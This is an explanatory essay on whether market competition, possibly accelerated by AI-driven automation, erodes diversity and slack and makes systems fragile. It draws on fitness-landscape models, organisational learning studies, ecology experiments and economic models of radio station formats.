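# Does competition under advanced automation reduce diversity and make systems fragile?

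## What exactly does the claim say?

In a competitive market, firms that make better or cheaper goods grow, and their rivals copy them or close. Economists usually count this as a strength because customers gain, but writers on ecology, economics and catastrophic risk have worried that the same process can make systems fragile. If everyone adopts whatever works best today, a population of firms, machines or crops may end up much alike, and an event that nobody prepared for can then harm all of it at once. A newer worry is that AI systems, which can take over design, decisions and production from people, may push competitors towards the same solutions faster.

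The worry is about systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails and not just one of its members. A bakery's bankruptcy hurts its owner and staff, but the system has failed when the town has no bread.

### The chain of four links

The claim is really four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Competition rewards present performance.
2. Designs that perform worse now disappear.
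3. The designs that remain share weaknesses, so a new kind of shock hits them together.
4. Automation speeds up or strengthens the other three steps.

The word "design" covers a good deal: a product, a crop variety, a business plan, a rule for making decisions.

A firm that prepares for a rare disaster pays now and earns nothing from it until the disaster comes, while a rival that doesn't prepare can cut its prices immediately. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on why civilisations might die out, bases its argument on this asymmetry. It also notes that the asymmetry disappears when disasters are frequent and mostly survivable, because the prepared then outlast the unprepared and competition favours preparation, much as frequent infections favoured animals with good immune systems. The claim can therefore apply only to shocks that are rare, or new, or so severe that nobody is left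 to profit from having prepared.

Under selection, better-performing designs spread and worse ones disappear through death, bankruptcy or imitation. Imitation can eliminate a design without any firm failing. Engineers also merge designs on purpose. *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim's paper on whether technological complexity could end in collapse, gives the example of a common rule that programmers should replace two pieces of code that do the same job with one. The program becomes easier to maintain and probably has fewer bugs, but any bug left in the shared code affects every part that calls it. Losing a design matters most when it is hard to recover. Manheim points out that people discard old equipment, and that techniques are lost when the workers who knew them leave. Selection may also leave a population with a design that no small change improves, even though a very different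 design would perform better. Biologists picture this with a map of performance called a fitness landscape.

The surviving designs may be few without sharing weaknesses, because even three firms can differ in everything that matters for a given shock. Thirty firms can also depend on the same part without knowing it. Manheim describes how carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but found that their metallic paint suppliers all bought pigment from a single factory, which the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down. Designs can also share a method. Computer processors from different makers had closely related security flaws, known as Spectre, because they all used the same technique of guessing which instruction would come next and starting on it early.

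Automation could affect several steps in the chain. Software can copy a successful design in minutes where people would need months, and it can trim costs that a human manager would never notice. Automation may also remove the people who improvise when a machine fails. Manheim argues that human organisations compensate for much of the fragility of technical systems, and cites Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, for the view that competition forces humans out of the loop as optimisation continues. This part of the claim is to some extent a forecast, because advanced automation means AI systems doing most of the design, decision and production work that people did before, which goes well beyond faster software.

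### The basic terms

**Competition** occurs when several parties need or want something that not all of them can have. Two bakeries on one street compete for customers, plants for light, and states for military advantage, although the consequences of losing differ greatly.

**Diversity** has three components, and Stirling (2007), in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society*, treats each as necessary and none as sufficient. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, defines variety as the number of types, balance as how evenly the members are spread over the types, and disparity as how much the types differ. A town that eats rye bread, flatbread and baguettes in equal amounts is more diverse than one that eats mostly baguettes or one that eats only three kinds of baguette.

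A standard formula combines variety and balance into an "effective number" of types. If type $i$ has the share $p_i$ of the total, then

$$D = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

If three breads each have a third of the market, $D = 3$. If one bread has 90% and the others have 5% each, $D$ falls to about 1.5. All three breads are still on sale, but diversity by this measure has halved. Counting surviving designs can therefore miss most of a decline in diversity.

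Disparity is harder to measure, and one of van Dam's examples implies that a system with a higher diversity score can be more fragile. Suppose two towns each have three industries of equal size, and each industry employs three occupations. In the first town, all three industries need electricians and have no other occupation in common. In the second, each pair of industries shares a different occupation. Any two industries overlap to the same degree in both towns, so a measure that compares industries pair by pair gives both towns the same score. Van Dam's own measure, which looks at the whole set of occupations, gives the first town the higher diversity, 2.08 against 1.89. But an electricians' strike would stop all three industries in the first town, whereas a strike by any one occupation in the second would stop at most two.

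**Response diversity** addresses this problem because it describes how differently the members of a system react to the same shock. If one bakery heats its oven with wood, another with gas and a third with electricity, the town still has bread during a power cut. The idea comes from ecology, where *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* explains it through species that do the same job in an ecosystem. If they all react alike to a disturbance, having many adds little protection. Response diversity is always relative to a particular shock. The three ovens protect the town's bread supply against a power cut but not against a flour shortage.

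**Fragility** is the tendency of a system to lose much of its function when conditions leave the range it was built or selected for. Racing tyres, for example, grip a dry track better than ordinary tyres but slide in the rain. A fragile system can be well made, and it may fail less often than its rivals for years. Manheim makes a related point about computer networks, which keep running through the faults their designers planned for, though the designers often cut the number of backups to what those faults require.

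**Resilience** is the ability of a system to keep its function, or recover it, after a shock. A household that cooks on a camping stove during a power cut is resilient in that respect. A system can be resilient even when one of its members is not. For example, a town's bread supply may survive because a failing bakery closes and a better one takes over its customers.

**Correlated failure** means that failures happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose three bakeries each close unexpectedly on one day in ten. If the causes are unrelated, all three close together on one day in a thousand. If every closure comes from a fault in their shared power line, all three close together on one day in ten, a hundred times as often. Each bakery closes equally often in both cases, so no owner can discover the danger from their own closures, and none has an obvious private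 reason to pay for removing it.

### Lost diversity and lost slack

A system can become fragile because everyone uses the same design, or because each design has no slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs for its present performance. Discussions of efficiency often do not distinguish these two causes. *The Security Value of Inefficiency*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security written during the COVID-19 pandemic, lists extra inventory, overcapacity and the use of many small suppliers as kinds of inefficiency that make a society safer. The first two are slack. Many small suppliers add diversity if they differ from one another.

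Slack and diversity can each exist without the other. Manheim observes that technology usually relies on one system with a nearly identical backup, whereas in an ecosystem many different species can fill the same niche. The backup provides slack without diversity. It helps when a worn part breaks, but if the design is faulty, it fails along with the original. A street of very different restaurants that each keep no more than a day's food has diversity without slack, and a week of blocked roads would close them all.

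Slack can be unplanned. The Conversation's *Blessed are the wastrels, for their surplus could save the Earth* argues that the waste in rich countries' food systems is a reserve, since people could eat less meat and throw less food away after a disaster. A campaign for efficiency could remove this unplanned reserve without making farms more alike.

A system that failed lacked slack if the same design would have survived with a larger reserve, and it lacked diversity if a different design would have survived with the same reserve. Sometimes both are true, because the two routes overlap. When every firm in an industry copies the practice of holding almost no stock, the industry loses its slack through a monoculture, a population in which nearly all members share one design, component or decision rule. Diversity is also partly a form of slack, because keeping a second-best design available means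 spending money that present performance does not require. The remedies still differ, since a larger warehouse does not help against a flaw in the only product it holds.

### Where the idea came from

Vernor Vinge, a professor of mathematics and computer science, gave an early and vivid version of the claim in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, which won the Hugo Award in 2000. One of the societies in the novel, Namqem, is "a triumph of distributed automation". It relies on free enterprise, has no central planner, and avoids the familiar ways in which governments ruin themselves. But decade after decade it responds to pressure to allocate resources better, and "the margins of safety shrank". The densely connected moons that made it rich are also a choke point. Vinge is mostly describing a loss of slack. The software in the novel is also dangerous, as the computer scientist Alex Groce stresses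 in a review, because it contains layers of ancient programs that nobody fully understands and that occasionally cause fatal accidents.

Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, developed a similar idea into an academic argument, the "fragile world hypothesis". *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* goes further, claiming that groups which spend resources on long-term survival lose to groups that do not. Its author insists that the argument is not about AI and would hold even if nobody had ever thought of AI. One reader replied that the essay assumes near-perfect competition and no foresight, and pointed to the worldwide agreement to stop using CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. The author conceded that much of this could easily be right. The exchange was about how strong competition is in practice, which the logic of competition alone cannot settle.

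### What would count as proof

A case supports the whole claim only if competition caused the loss of variety *and* that loss caused or worsened the failure. Many famous cases do not meet both conditions. The Irish potato famine of the 1840s, the usual warning about monoculture, shows that a blight can destroy a uniform crop, but not why the farmers all grew the same potato. The pigment factory is a clear case of shared dependence, but Manheim's account does not describe competition driving out rival pigment makers. Cases with the opposite gap are just as common, as when competitive pressure reduces an industry to two designs that no shock has yet tested.

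Competition is not necessarily the cause when a market turns out to be fragile. The economists Capponi, Du and Stiglitz find that firms early in a supply chain invest too little in capacity and resilience and pass the costs on to the firms they supply. Their remedies include policies that enhance competition, so the fragility in such a market may come from too little competition.

Ecology has an example of a fuller test. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026), in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, used records from 150 grassland plots in Germany to work out how 96 plant species respond to more intensive land use. They then cut pieces of turf from 39 of the plots, divided each into four, and moved them to a common garden, where the quarters received different combinations of mowing and fertiliser over three growing seasons.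 More intensive land use reduced response diversity both in the field and in the garden. Communities with more response diversity kept their function steadier, which the team judged by how little the light reflected from the vegetation changed. But these communities also tended to lose species with few replacements, which made their composition less stable.

The study measures both the cause of the lost diversity and its consequence in one system, which is rare. But it does not test the claim about competition, because farmers and experimenters imposed the mowing and fertiliser, although these did change which plants outcompeted the others. The shock was also a larger or smaller amount of something the grasslands had already experienced, rather than a new kind of disturbance.

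Testing the effect of automation also requires comparing similar contests with and without it. Industries settled on dominant designs long before computers existed, so a uniform industry that uses AI is weak evidence of that effect unless it became uniform faster or more completely than it would have without AI.

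## How can competition trap a population on a local optimum?

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement across a landscape, an idea that economists and engineers have since borrowed. Each point on the landscape is a possible combination of genes, with similar combinations close together, and its height represents how well an organism with that combination survives and breeds. Selection moves a population uphill on this fitness landscape because slightly better variants leave more offspring. It doesn't move a population downhill to reach a higher peak, so the population may stay on a low peak, called a local optimum. A firm climbs in the same way when it makes small changes to its product and keeps the profitable ones.

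The number of peaks depends on how much the parts of a design affect one another. If a baker can choose the oven without thinking about the dough, small improvements to each will lead to the best combination. But if slow-rising dough bakes well only in a wood-fired oven, switching to that dough without changing the oven makes the bread worse, and the baker may never find out that changing both would improve it.

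The biologist Stuart Kauffman turned this into a model with two numbers. A design has $N$ parts, each in one of two states, and each part makes a random contribution to the score that depends on its own state and on the states of $K$ other parts. When $K = 0$, each part has a best state whatever the others do, so there is a single peak. As $K$ rises, peaks multiply. At the maximum, $K = N - 1$, changing any part redraws every contribution, and neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. A design is then a peak if it happens to be the best of a group of $N + 1$, itself and its $N$ neighbours, which has a probability of $1/(N+1)$. There are $2^N$ designs, so the expected number of peaks is

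$$\frac{2^N}{N+1}$$

That is 2 peaks for three parts, about 93 for ten and almost 50,000 for twenty. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a prediction from Kauffman's models that rugged landscapes trap populations on local optima.

### Eight firms and eight designs

Suppose a design has three parts, each in state 0 or 1, and eight firms each start with a different one of the eight possible designs. In every round, each firm considers the three designs that differ from its own in one part and switches to the best of them if that raises its score. The scores are invented.

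| Design | Score | Best single change | Where the firm stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.60 | none | 000 |
| 001 | 0.40 | to 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 0.50 | to 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 0.30 | to 000 | 000 |
| 011 | 0.45 | to 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 0.35 | to 111 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.55 | to 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.90 | none | 111 |

Four firms stop at 000 and four at 111, and their average score is 0.75. The firms at 000 stay there because every change they can try lowers their score. Diversity, measured as the effective number of designs, has fallen from 8 to 2. Local search won't reduce it further, because firms that only look near their own design don't discover the better one across the valley.

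Once the firms can see each other's results, the four at 000 copy 111, or they go bankrupt and firms that use 111 take over their customers. Either way, every remaining firm uses 111, and the average rises to 0.90. Imitation and selection have removed the variety that local search had left, and for now nobody has a reason to regret it.

Then conditions change and the score of 111 drops to 0.10, taking the whole uniform population with it. A mixed population would have averaged 0.35, since half its firms would still be using 000 and scoring 0.60. The uniform population recovers only to 0.55, by moving to 110. Design 000 is now the best available, but no firm still uses it, and reaching it from 110 takes two changes, the first of which lowers the score. In the mixed population, the damaged firms could have copied 000 at once.

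This doesn't prove the mixed population is better. The uniform one was ahead by 0.15 in every round before the shock, and it is behind by 0.25 in the round of the shock and by 0.05 in each round afterwards, so a long enough run of good rounds makes up for the loss. Variety is worth giving up 0.15 in each good round if such shocks are common, or if a firm can't survive a round at 0.10, in which case a shock wipes out the whole industry when it is uniform and half of it when it is mixed.

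Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, applied this kind of model to organisations. Because an organisation's features interact, the peak a firm finds depends on where it started, and its form at founding has a lasting effect. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) take Levinthal's work to mean that local adaptation and selection drive firms to the closest peak, "which may be very far from optimality". If starting points matter this much, variety among firms depends on variety among founders, and an industry in which every newcomer starts with the market leader's design has already lost that variety. Interaction should also make it harder to adapt when the environment changes, because replacing a part that no longer works may disrupt the parts that interact with it.

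The eight firms copy each other perfectly, which real firms can't do. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that companies vary and undergo selection but can't replicate themselves as bacteria do, and that large differences in efficiency between firms persist. A copied algorithm, by contrast, performs as well as the original. If this is right, difficulty in copying has protected variety among firms, and the example fits software better than it fits most businesses. The example also assumes that firms sharing a peak don't reduce each other's gains. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes: Competitive Strategies in the Presence of a Common Objective*, a different paper from Levinthal's despite the similar title, drops that assumption, so a firm's gain from a design also depends on rivals pursuing the same market. Competition can then reward firms for being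 different.

### How organisations stop learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, gave a reason why organisations that learn from experience might give up variety without intending to. He called the search for new possibilities exploration and the use of known ones exploitation. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, so organisations get better at it, which increases its returns further. As a result, they explore less, even where their long-run success depends on exploration.

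March's first model describes a single organisation in a world with 30 features, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty members hold beliefs about these features, some right, some wrong and some blank, and the organisation has an official code of beliefs that begins blank. Members gradually adopt the code, and the code moves towards the majority view among members who are right more often than it is. March ran each version 80 times. The members and the code always ended in complete agreement, though not necessarily on the right beliefs. Learning then stopped, because the code changes only when some members deviate from it. Organisations ended up with more correct beliefs when their members adopted the code slowly, and did best when the code also changed quickly.

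A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. While the group was learning, most of the gains from this variety came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones. March points out that individuals have no obvious incentive to learn slowly when others learn fast.

March then let the world change, giving every feature a 2% chance of flipping in each period. With fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because members who all agreed could not correct one another. When each member instead had a 10% chance per period of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different. He adds that recruits selected for having beliefs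 close to the code would be much less useful. In this model, losing variety does lead to failure under new conditions, as the claim about fragility requires, but the variety disappears through teaching inside one organisation, not through competition.

March's second model, which deals with competition, partly goes against the claim. Several organisations each draw a result from a bell curve, and only the best result wins. With two contestants, the one with the higher average has the advantage, however much its results vary. As more contestants join, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. Suppose a firm faces 99 identical rivals, and its results are half a standard deviation worse than theirs on average but spread twice as widely. It wins about 7% of the time, while each rival wins about 1%.

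Variable results hurt a firm that is trying to avoid coming last. A market in which the weakest firms close should therefore favour safe and familiar methods, while a race for a single prize should favour risky ones. March thought that information technology would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their quality, which would help a firm avoid last place but might reduce its chance of first. His calculation assumes that the contestants' results are independent, so it doesn't apply to a hundred firms that all gamble on the same unproven technology, because they take risks without being diverse.

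### Does faster copying make groups worse at finding solutions?

David Lazer and Allan Friedman tested the effect of copying in a 2007 simulation based on the NK model. Each simulated problem-solver copied a contact who was doing better or, if there was none, tried a small change of its own. Groups in which information travelled quickly did better at first but worse in the end, because a mediocre solution spread to everyone before anyone found a good one.

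*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite in human groups. In each of 256 online sessions, 16 people worked on a complex problem and could see the solutions of their neighbours in a network. Sharing helped, as in the simulation, but efficient networks, through which information passes in few steps, did better than inefficient ones, even on a type of problem that should have favoured inefficient networks. Mason and Watts attribute this to the participants' choices between exploring and exploiting, which varied with the network, strategic considerations and how much higher the best peak was than the others.

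*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) supports Lazer and Friedman. In 16 competitions between groups of data scientists working on statistical models, the groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. But these participants searched greedily and adopted only better solutions, which is close to the rule in the original simulation, so Mason and Watts could still be right about people who choose more freely.

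The disagreement may come from differences in how people learn from one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members follow the most common solution, and less connected networks do better when members copy the most successful person. Following the majority presumably slows the spread of any single new idea. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can also combine their different skills to find solutions that none of them could find alone. When copying dominates, a group arranged in a line, where people see only their neighbours, does better than one in which everyone is connected. The fully connected group does better when people mainly collaborate. A densely connected group can get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

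Rivals in a market rarely pool their skills, and they have strong reasons to copy whoever is most successful. Their situation is therefore closer to the cases where fast copying does harm than to those where it helps, although none of these studies used real firms.

Copying can also reduce variety without improving the answers. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when an equally good alternative existed. Sharing facts may be less harmful than sharing answers. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) varied the networks of 16-person groups and found that dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. Work listed under *Collective cognition* on Lazer's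 research page found that constant contact raises the average quality of solutions but lowers the quality of the best one, and that intermittent contact gives a better balance.

In *A tortoise–hare pattern seen in adapting structured and unstructured populations*, Nahum, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2015) ran a comparable test on bacteria. They split *E. coli* into 96 subpopulations and allowed migration either only between neighbours or between any two. With local migration, the bacteria adapted more slowly but ended up fitter. The team had found the same pattern in NK simulations, but only on rugged landscapes, which have many peaks. On a landscape with one peak, populations with local migration started more slowly and never overtook the others. The researchers therefore take the overtaking in *E. coli* as a sign that the bacteria's fitness landscape has several peaks.

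The divided bacteria eventually lose their variety, because once one subpopulation reaches the highest peak found so far, its descendants should spread to the rest. In this experiment and in the network studies, variety helps because it improves the search. The results support the idea that quick mixing can strand a population on a lower peak. They do not support the further idea that the population is then more fragile, because the experimenters did not subject the winners to a new kind of shock.

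### Slack and drift

Weaker competition, like dividing a population, can protect designs that are not yet good. *Studies On Slack*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order, and an incomplete eye is useless. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. Under perfectly intense competition, an animal with the first part always loses to animals with none, so the eye never evolves. If competition relaxes, perhaps because a disaster has left empty land to recolonise, some animals with the first part may survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the rest.

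Even mild selection can close off such a route. If the extra food means that animals with the first part have 1% fewer surviving young, their share of the population falls to a little over a third of its starting level after 100 generations, and to less than a hundredth after 500.

Alexander also explains why a species that would benefit from slack doesn't simply acquire it. Neighbours replace any individual that competes less hard than they do, so the slack has to come from rules that bind everyone. He mentions universities that give researchers tenure, and the tariffs that, on his admittedly tentative account, gave Japanese carmakers time to develop better production methods. Preparing for rare disasters is difficult for the same reason. On another of his planets, animals that devote resources to a shield against solar flares lose out to unshielded ones between flares.

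Slack has a drawback because most ways of leaving a peak are bad. A population free from pressure may wander aimlessly instead of crossing a valley. Suppose a firm at 000 could survive any score and changed one part at random in each round. In the long run it would spend equal time on all eight designs and average about 0.51, less than the 0.60 it would get by staying at 000. It would be at 111 in one round out of eight, but would leave in the next round. Alexander accepts this point. He writes that without any competition a few animals might drift into having eyes, but the eyes would not spread, and that the best conditions lie somewhere between total competition and none.

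Biologists can study this balance by varying population size, since chance has more influence over selection in a small population. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* simulates populations on eight landscapes that other researchers had measured in experiments. Larger populations generally reached higher points, although an intermediate size did notably well on two of the landscapes. So more chance was mostly a disadvantage, at least early on, but populations may need much longer to cross a valley.

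Chance may still preserve differences between populations. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* followed 24 small and 6 large populations of *E. coli* for 500 generations, with the large ones about 50 times the size of the small. The small populations adapted more unevenly than the large ones. Such variety might become valuable after a later shock, but it comes from some populations doing worse than others.

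### Are there really so many traps?

A landscape with three parts may make trapping look more likely than it is. A real organism has thousands of genes, and a large firm can change many things. Each is trapped only if no change to any one of them would improve it. In Kauffman's most rugged case, the chance that a given design is a peak is one in four with three parts but only one in 1,001 with a thousand. Many changes also make no difference to performance, and a population can drift through these until it finds an improvement. Firms in market economies keep innovating, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which they quickly get stuck.

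A population can still get trapped even though peaks make up such a small fraction of all designs, because it climbs from one design to a better one rather than choosing at random. Each improvement leaves fewer designs that are better still. For designs with a thousand parts on a fully random landscape, a climber typically gets stuck in fewer than ten steps. The objection therefore depends on real landscapes being smoother than that or having many neutral paths.

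*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes a long-running *E. coli* experiment in which populations were still becoming fitter after 60,000 generations. One population, however, appears to be trapped on a local optimum. It gained less fitness than any other between generations 40,000 and 60,000, even though it had the lowest fitness of the populations with normal mutation rates and so should have had the most room to improve.

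Fewer traps would not increase variety either. On a landscape with one peak, every firm that keeps improving arrives at the same design, even if none of them copies another. For example, *E. coli* populations kept apart in a simple glucose medium, where the landscape seems fairly smooth, tend to adapt in similar ways. If the objection is correct, competitors are more likely to end up with the same design, though it is less likely to be a poor one.

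## When does competition reduce variety, and when does it create it?

Competition leads every improving firm to the same design only if that design is worth as much to its hundredth user as to its first. That may be true of a cheaper way to keep accounts, but not of a street corner, where a second bakery takes customers from the first. When crowding makes a popular design less profitable, competition can push firms toward different designs instead of the same one. Ecologists have studied both outcomes for more than a century, and economists for almost as long.

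### Species that share a resource

In 1904 the zoologist Joseph Grinnell observed that species could not coexist on a shared resource, an idea ecologists now call competitive exclusion. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) recounts how Lotka and Volterra supported it with equations in the 1920s, and Park with laboratory experiments on two beetle species in 1948.

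The equations also show when exclusion does not happen. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of two species, each member of species 1 adds to its population at the rate

$$r_1\,(1 - a_{11}N_1 - a_{12}N_2)$$

Here $r_1$ is the growth rate of species 1 in an empty habitat, $a_{11}$ is how much each member of species 1 slows its own species' growth, and $a_{12}$ is how much each member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1. Species 2 has a matching equation with $a_{22}$ and $a_{21}$. On its own, species 2 stops growing when it reaches $1/a_{22}$. A few newcomers of species 1 then grow at the rate $r_1(1 - a_{12}/a_{22})$, which is positive only if $a_{12}$ is smaller than $a_{22}$. Likewise, species 2 can recover from rarity only if $a_{21}$ is smaller than $a_{11}$. Both species therefore persist when each slows its own growth more than it slows the other's.

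Suppose two plant species share a field, and each plant lowers its own species' growth by 1% of its full rate and the other species' growth by 0.6%. Either species alone levels off at 100 plants. If a few plants of the other species then arrive, they still grow at 40% of their full rate, and the two species settle at about 62 plants each. If each plant instead lowered the other species' growth by 1.2%, the newcomers would die out, and whichever species arrived first would remain alone in the field.

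A worse design can also survive, as long as the gap in performance is small compared with the advantage of being rare. If species 2 in the first case is a weaker competitor, so that every neighbour of either kind reduces its growth by one and a half times as much as before, its newcomers still grow, at 10% of their full rate. If every neighbour reduces its growth by twice as much as before, species 2 disappears.

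The ecologist Peter Chesson organised a general theory of coexistence around these two quantities in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit its own growth more than it limits its rivals' growth, for instance because the species use different resources or because predators concentrate on whichever prey is common. Equalising mechanisms narrow the gap in performance between species. Without a stabilising mechanism, a narrow gap only delays the loss of the weaker species.

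Changing conditions can also help competing species coexist. Two species can live on a single food source if one grows better when the supply is steady, the other grows better when it fluctuates, and each, when common, creates the pattern of supply that favours the other. Grinnell's rule therefore describes a constant environment with one scarce resource better than it describes many real habitats.

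### A shore and a meadow

On many rocky shores, the scarce resource is space on the rock. In June 1963, the zoologist Robert Paine began removing a predatory starfish from a strip of shore about 8 metres long and 2 metres high at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. He left the neighbouring strip alone. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that barnacles had occupied 60 to 80% of the space in the first strip by September. By the following June, young mussels and goose barnacles were crowding them out. The number of species there fell from 15 to 8, while the untouched strip looked the same as before. Paine expected mussels to eventually dominate the strip without starfish.

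The effect depends on which predator is removed. A starfish can eat 20 to 60 barnacles at once, which clears a patch of rock for other species. Predatory snails became 10 to 20 times as dense after the starfish were gone, but they eat one barnacle at a time and leave the empty shells in place. Their increase had no apparent effect on the number of species.

The experiment supports the second link of the claim, that worse competitors disappear when nothing interrupts the competition, but it covered only one strip. How far diversity fell depends on which species are counted. Lafferty and Suchanek point out that Paine's figures cover only species that occupy the rock itself, while a mussel bed gives hundreds of others a place to live. At Tatoosh Island, also in Washington, the whole community contained about 45 species where starfish kept the mussels away and more than 300 where mussels had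 taken over.

So the mussels reduced variety on the rock but increased it among their shells. Technologies can have a similar effect. One operating system may displace its rivals and still support thousands of different programs, but the programs all depend on it, as the animals in the mussel bed depend on the mussels.

Fertilising a meadow leads to a loss of plant species, even though it gives every plant more food. In *Competition for light causes plant biodiversity loss after eutrophication*, Hautier, Niklaus and Hector (2009) prevented this loss in experimental grassland communities by adding light beneath the leaf canopy of fertilised plots. The extra nutrients had evidently reduced diversity by making the plants compete harder for light. According to Utrecht University's *Light competition drives the effects of herbivores and nutrients on plant diversity*, Hautier and an international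 team later found direct evidence of the same mechanism in natural grasslands, where plant-eating animals protected diversity by easing the competition for light.

A plant that is bad at reaching light may survive on poor soil if it is good at extracting nutrients. Fertiliser makes that ability nearly useless, so plants compete on height instead. If this interpretation is right, abundant nutrients can reduce variety by leaving fewer ways to succeed. A comparison website that ranks every product by price might similarly remove the advantage of firms that used to survive on quality or service.

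### Two stations and a thousand listeners

The economist Peter Steiner worked out in 1952 why competing radio stations might all broadcast the same thing. Suppose a town has 1,000 listeners, of whom 700 will listen only to format A and 300 only to format B. Advertisers pay stations in proportion to their audience, and stations with the same format share its listeners equally.

Suppose 700 listeners want format A and 300 want format B. Two rival stations both choose A, because each gets 350 listeners there and would get only 300 by switching to B. A third station chooses B, because it would get 300 listeners there and only 233 if it shared format A with the other two. A single owner of two stations offers both formats, because a second station with format A would only take listeners from the first.

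Whether rival stations duplicate each other depends on how evenly listeners are split between formats. If 600 listeners want A and 400 want B, two stations choose different formats, because splitting A's audience would give each only 300 listeners. They both choose A only when more than two-thirds of the audience want it. A very small minority goes unserved until many stations have entered. If 950 listeners want A and 50 want B, the twentieth station is the first with a clear reason to choose B.

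Steiner's argument supports monopoly only if listeners switch off when they can't have their favourite format. Suppose instead that fans of B will listen to A when B isn't available. The owner of two stations can then reach all 1,000 listeners with one station and save the cost of the other. It also takes more competing stations before one offers B. Three stations with format A get 333 listeners each, more than the 300 that one of them would get with B. A fourth station would choose B, because it would get 300 listeners with B and only 250 with A.

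| Who owns the stations | Fans of B switch off without B | Fans of B accept A |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | A, A | A, A |
| Three rivals | A, A, B | A, A, A |
| Four rivals | A, A, A, B | A, A, A, B |
| One owner of two stations | A, B | A, second station closed |

Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005) note in *The media and advertising* that early media researchers worried about both duplicated programmes and programmes aimed at the lowest common denominator.

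In *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves*, Spitzer applied the model to television news in a town where 700 viewers prefer a moderate slant, 150 a liberal one and 150 a conservative one. Three rival stations all choose the moderate slant. If two merge, their owner usually moves one to a minority slant. But if viewers are very willing to watch their second choice, the owner stops providing news on one station instead. Spitzer favours allowing such mergers. The paper grew out of consulting work for the American broadcasters' association, although the association didn't pay for it.

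### Prices can push sellers apart

Steiner's stations choose from a short list of formats, but the sellers that the economist Harold Hotelling described in 1929 can choose any position along a line. If two bakeries on a street charge the same price, the customers living along it each go to the nearer one. A bakery that moves towards its rival keeps the customers behind it and gains some in front, so both end up in the middle. Neither has gained customers overall, and people who live at the far ends of the street have a longer walk. Hotelling thought this tendency explained why so many products, and even political parties, resemble one another.

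Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed in 1979 that Hotelling's conclusion doesn't hold when sellers also compete on price. Two identical bakeries next door to each other would keep cutting their prices until neither made a profit. When the three economists instead assumed that the inconvenience of a walk grows with the square of its length, they found that the sellers move to opposite ends of the street.

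Suppose there are 100 customers, and each would pay a dollar to avoid walking the whole street. If the bakeries are at opposite ends, each can charge a dollar above cost and earn \$50 from its half of the customers. If each is a quarter of the way in from its end, it can charge only 50 cents above cost and earns \$25. If they are side by side, they earn nothing. Price competition weakens as the bakeries move apart, so both have a reason to be different.

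Radio listeners pay nothing, so this protection has no value to a station. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, give an example in which two rival stations both settle in the middle of the line of tastes. A company that buys both moves them to the quarter points, and its profit per station rises by more than 80%. With different costs and less tolerant listeners, however, the company earns more by closing one of three stations. It may also keep its stations closer together than listeners would like, to leave no gap large enough for a newcomer. Whether mergers increase or reduce variety therefore has to be settled with evidence.

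### What happened when radio stations merged

A 1996 law raised the limits on how many radio stations one company could own in an American town, and raised them most in large markets. Berry and Waldfogel used this change to study how ownership affects variety, comparing 243 markets in 1993 and 1997. The average number of owners per market fell from 18.6 to 14.9. The number of formats rose almost everywhere, so they tested whether it rose faster where ownership had become more concentrated. In the largest markets, the average number of owners fell by about 9 while the number of formats rose by 4.2. In the smallest, ownership hardly changed and the number of formats rose by 2.7.

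Concentration raised the number of formats *per station* in almost every version of the analysis, but it also slowed the growth in the number of stations. The main analysis found an increase in the total number of formats, but several checks found no clear effect and one simple check suggested a decrease. This is fairly good evidence that a market with fewer competitors doesn't necessarily offer less choice, but weaker evidence that it offers more.

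The added variety was also rather shallow. Two stations in the same town with the same owner had similar but not identical formats 28% of the time, compared with 18% for unrelated stations. Berry and Waldfogel suspect that owners filled nearby positions to keep newcomers out, since the overlap was greater in larger markets, where a smaller gap could support a newcomer. Their count treats rock and alternative as two formats, although 14 of the 30 songs played most on rock stations were also in the top 30 for alternative stations. In van Dam's terms, the count measures how many types there are, not how much they differ.

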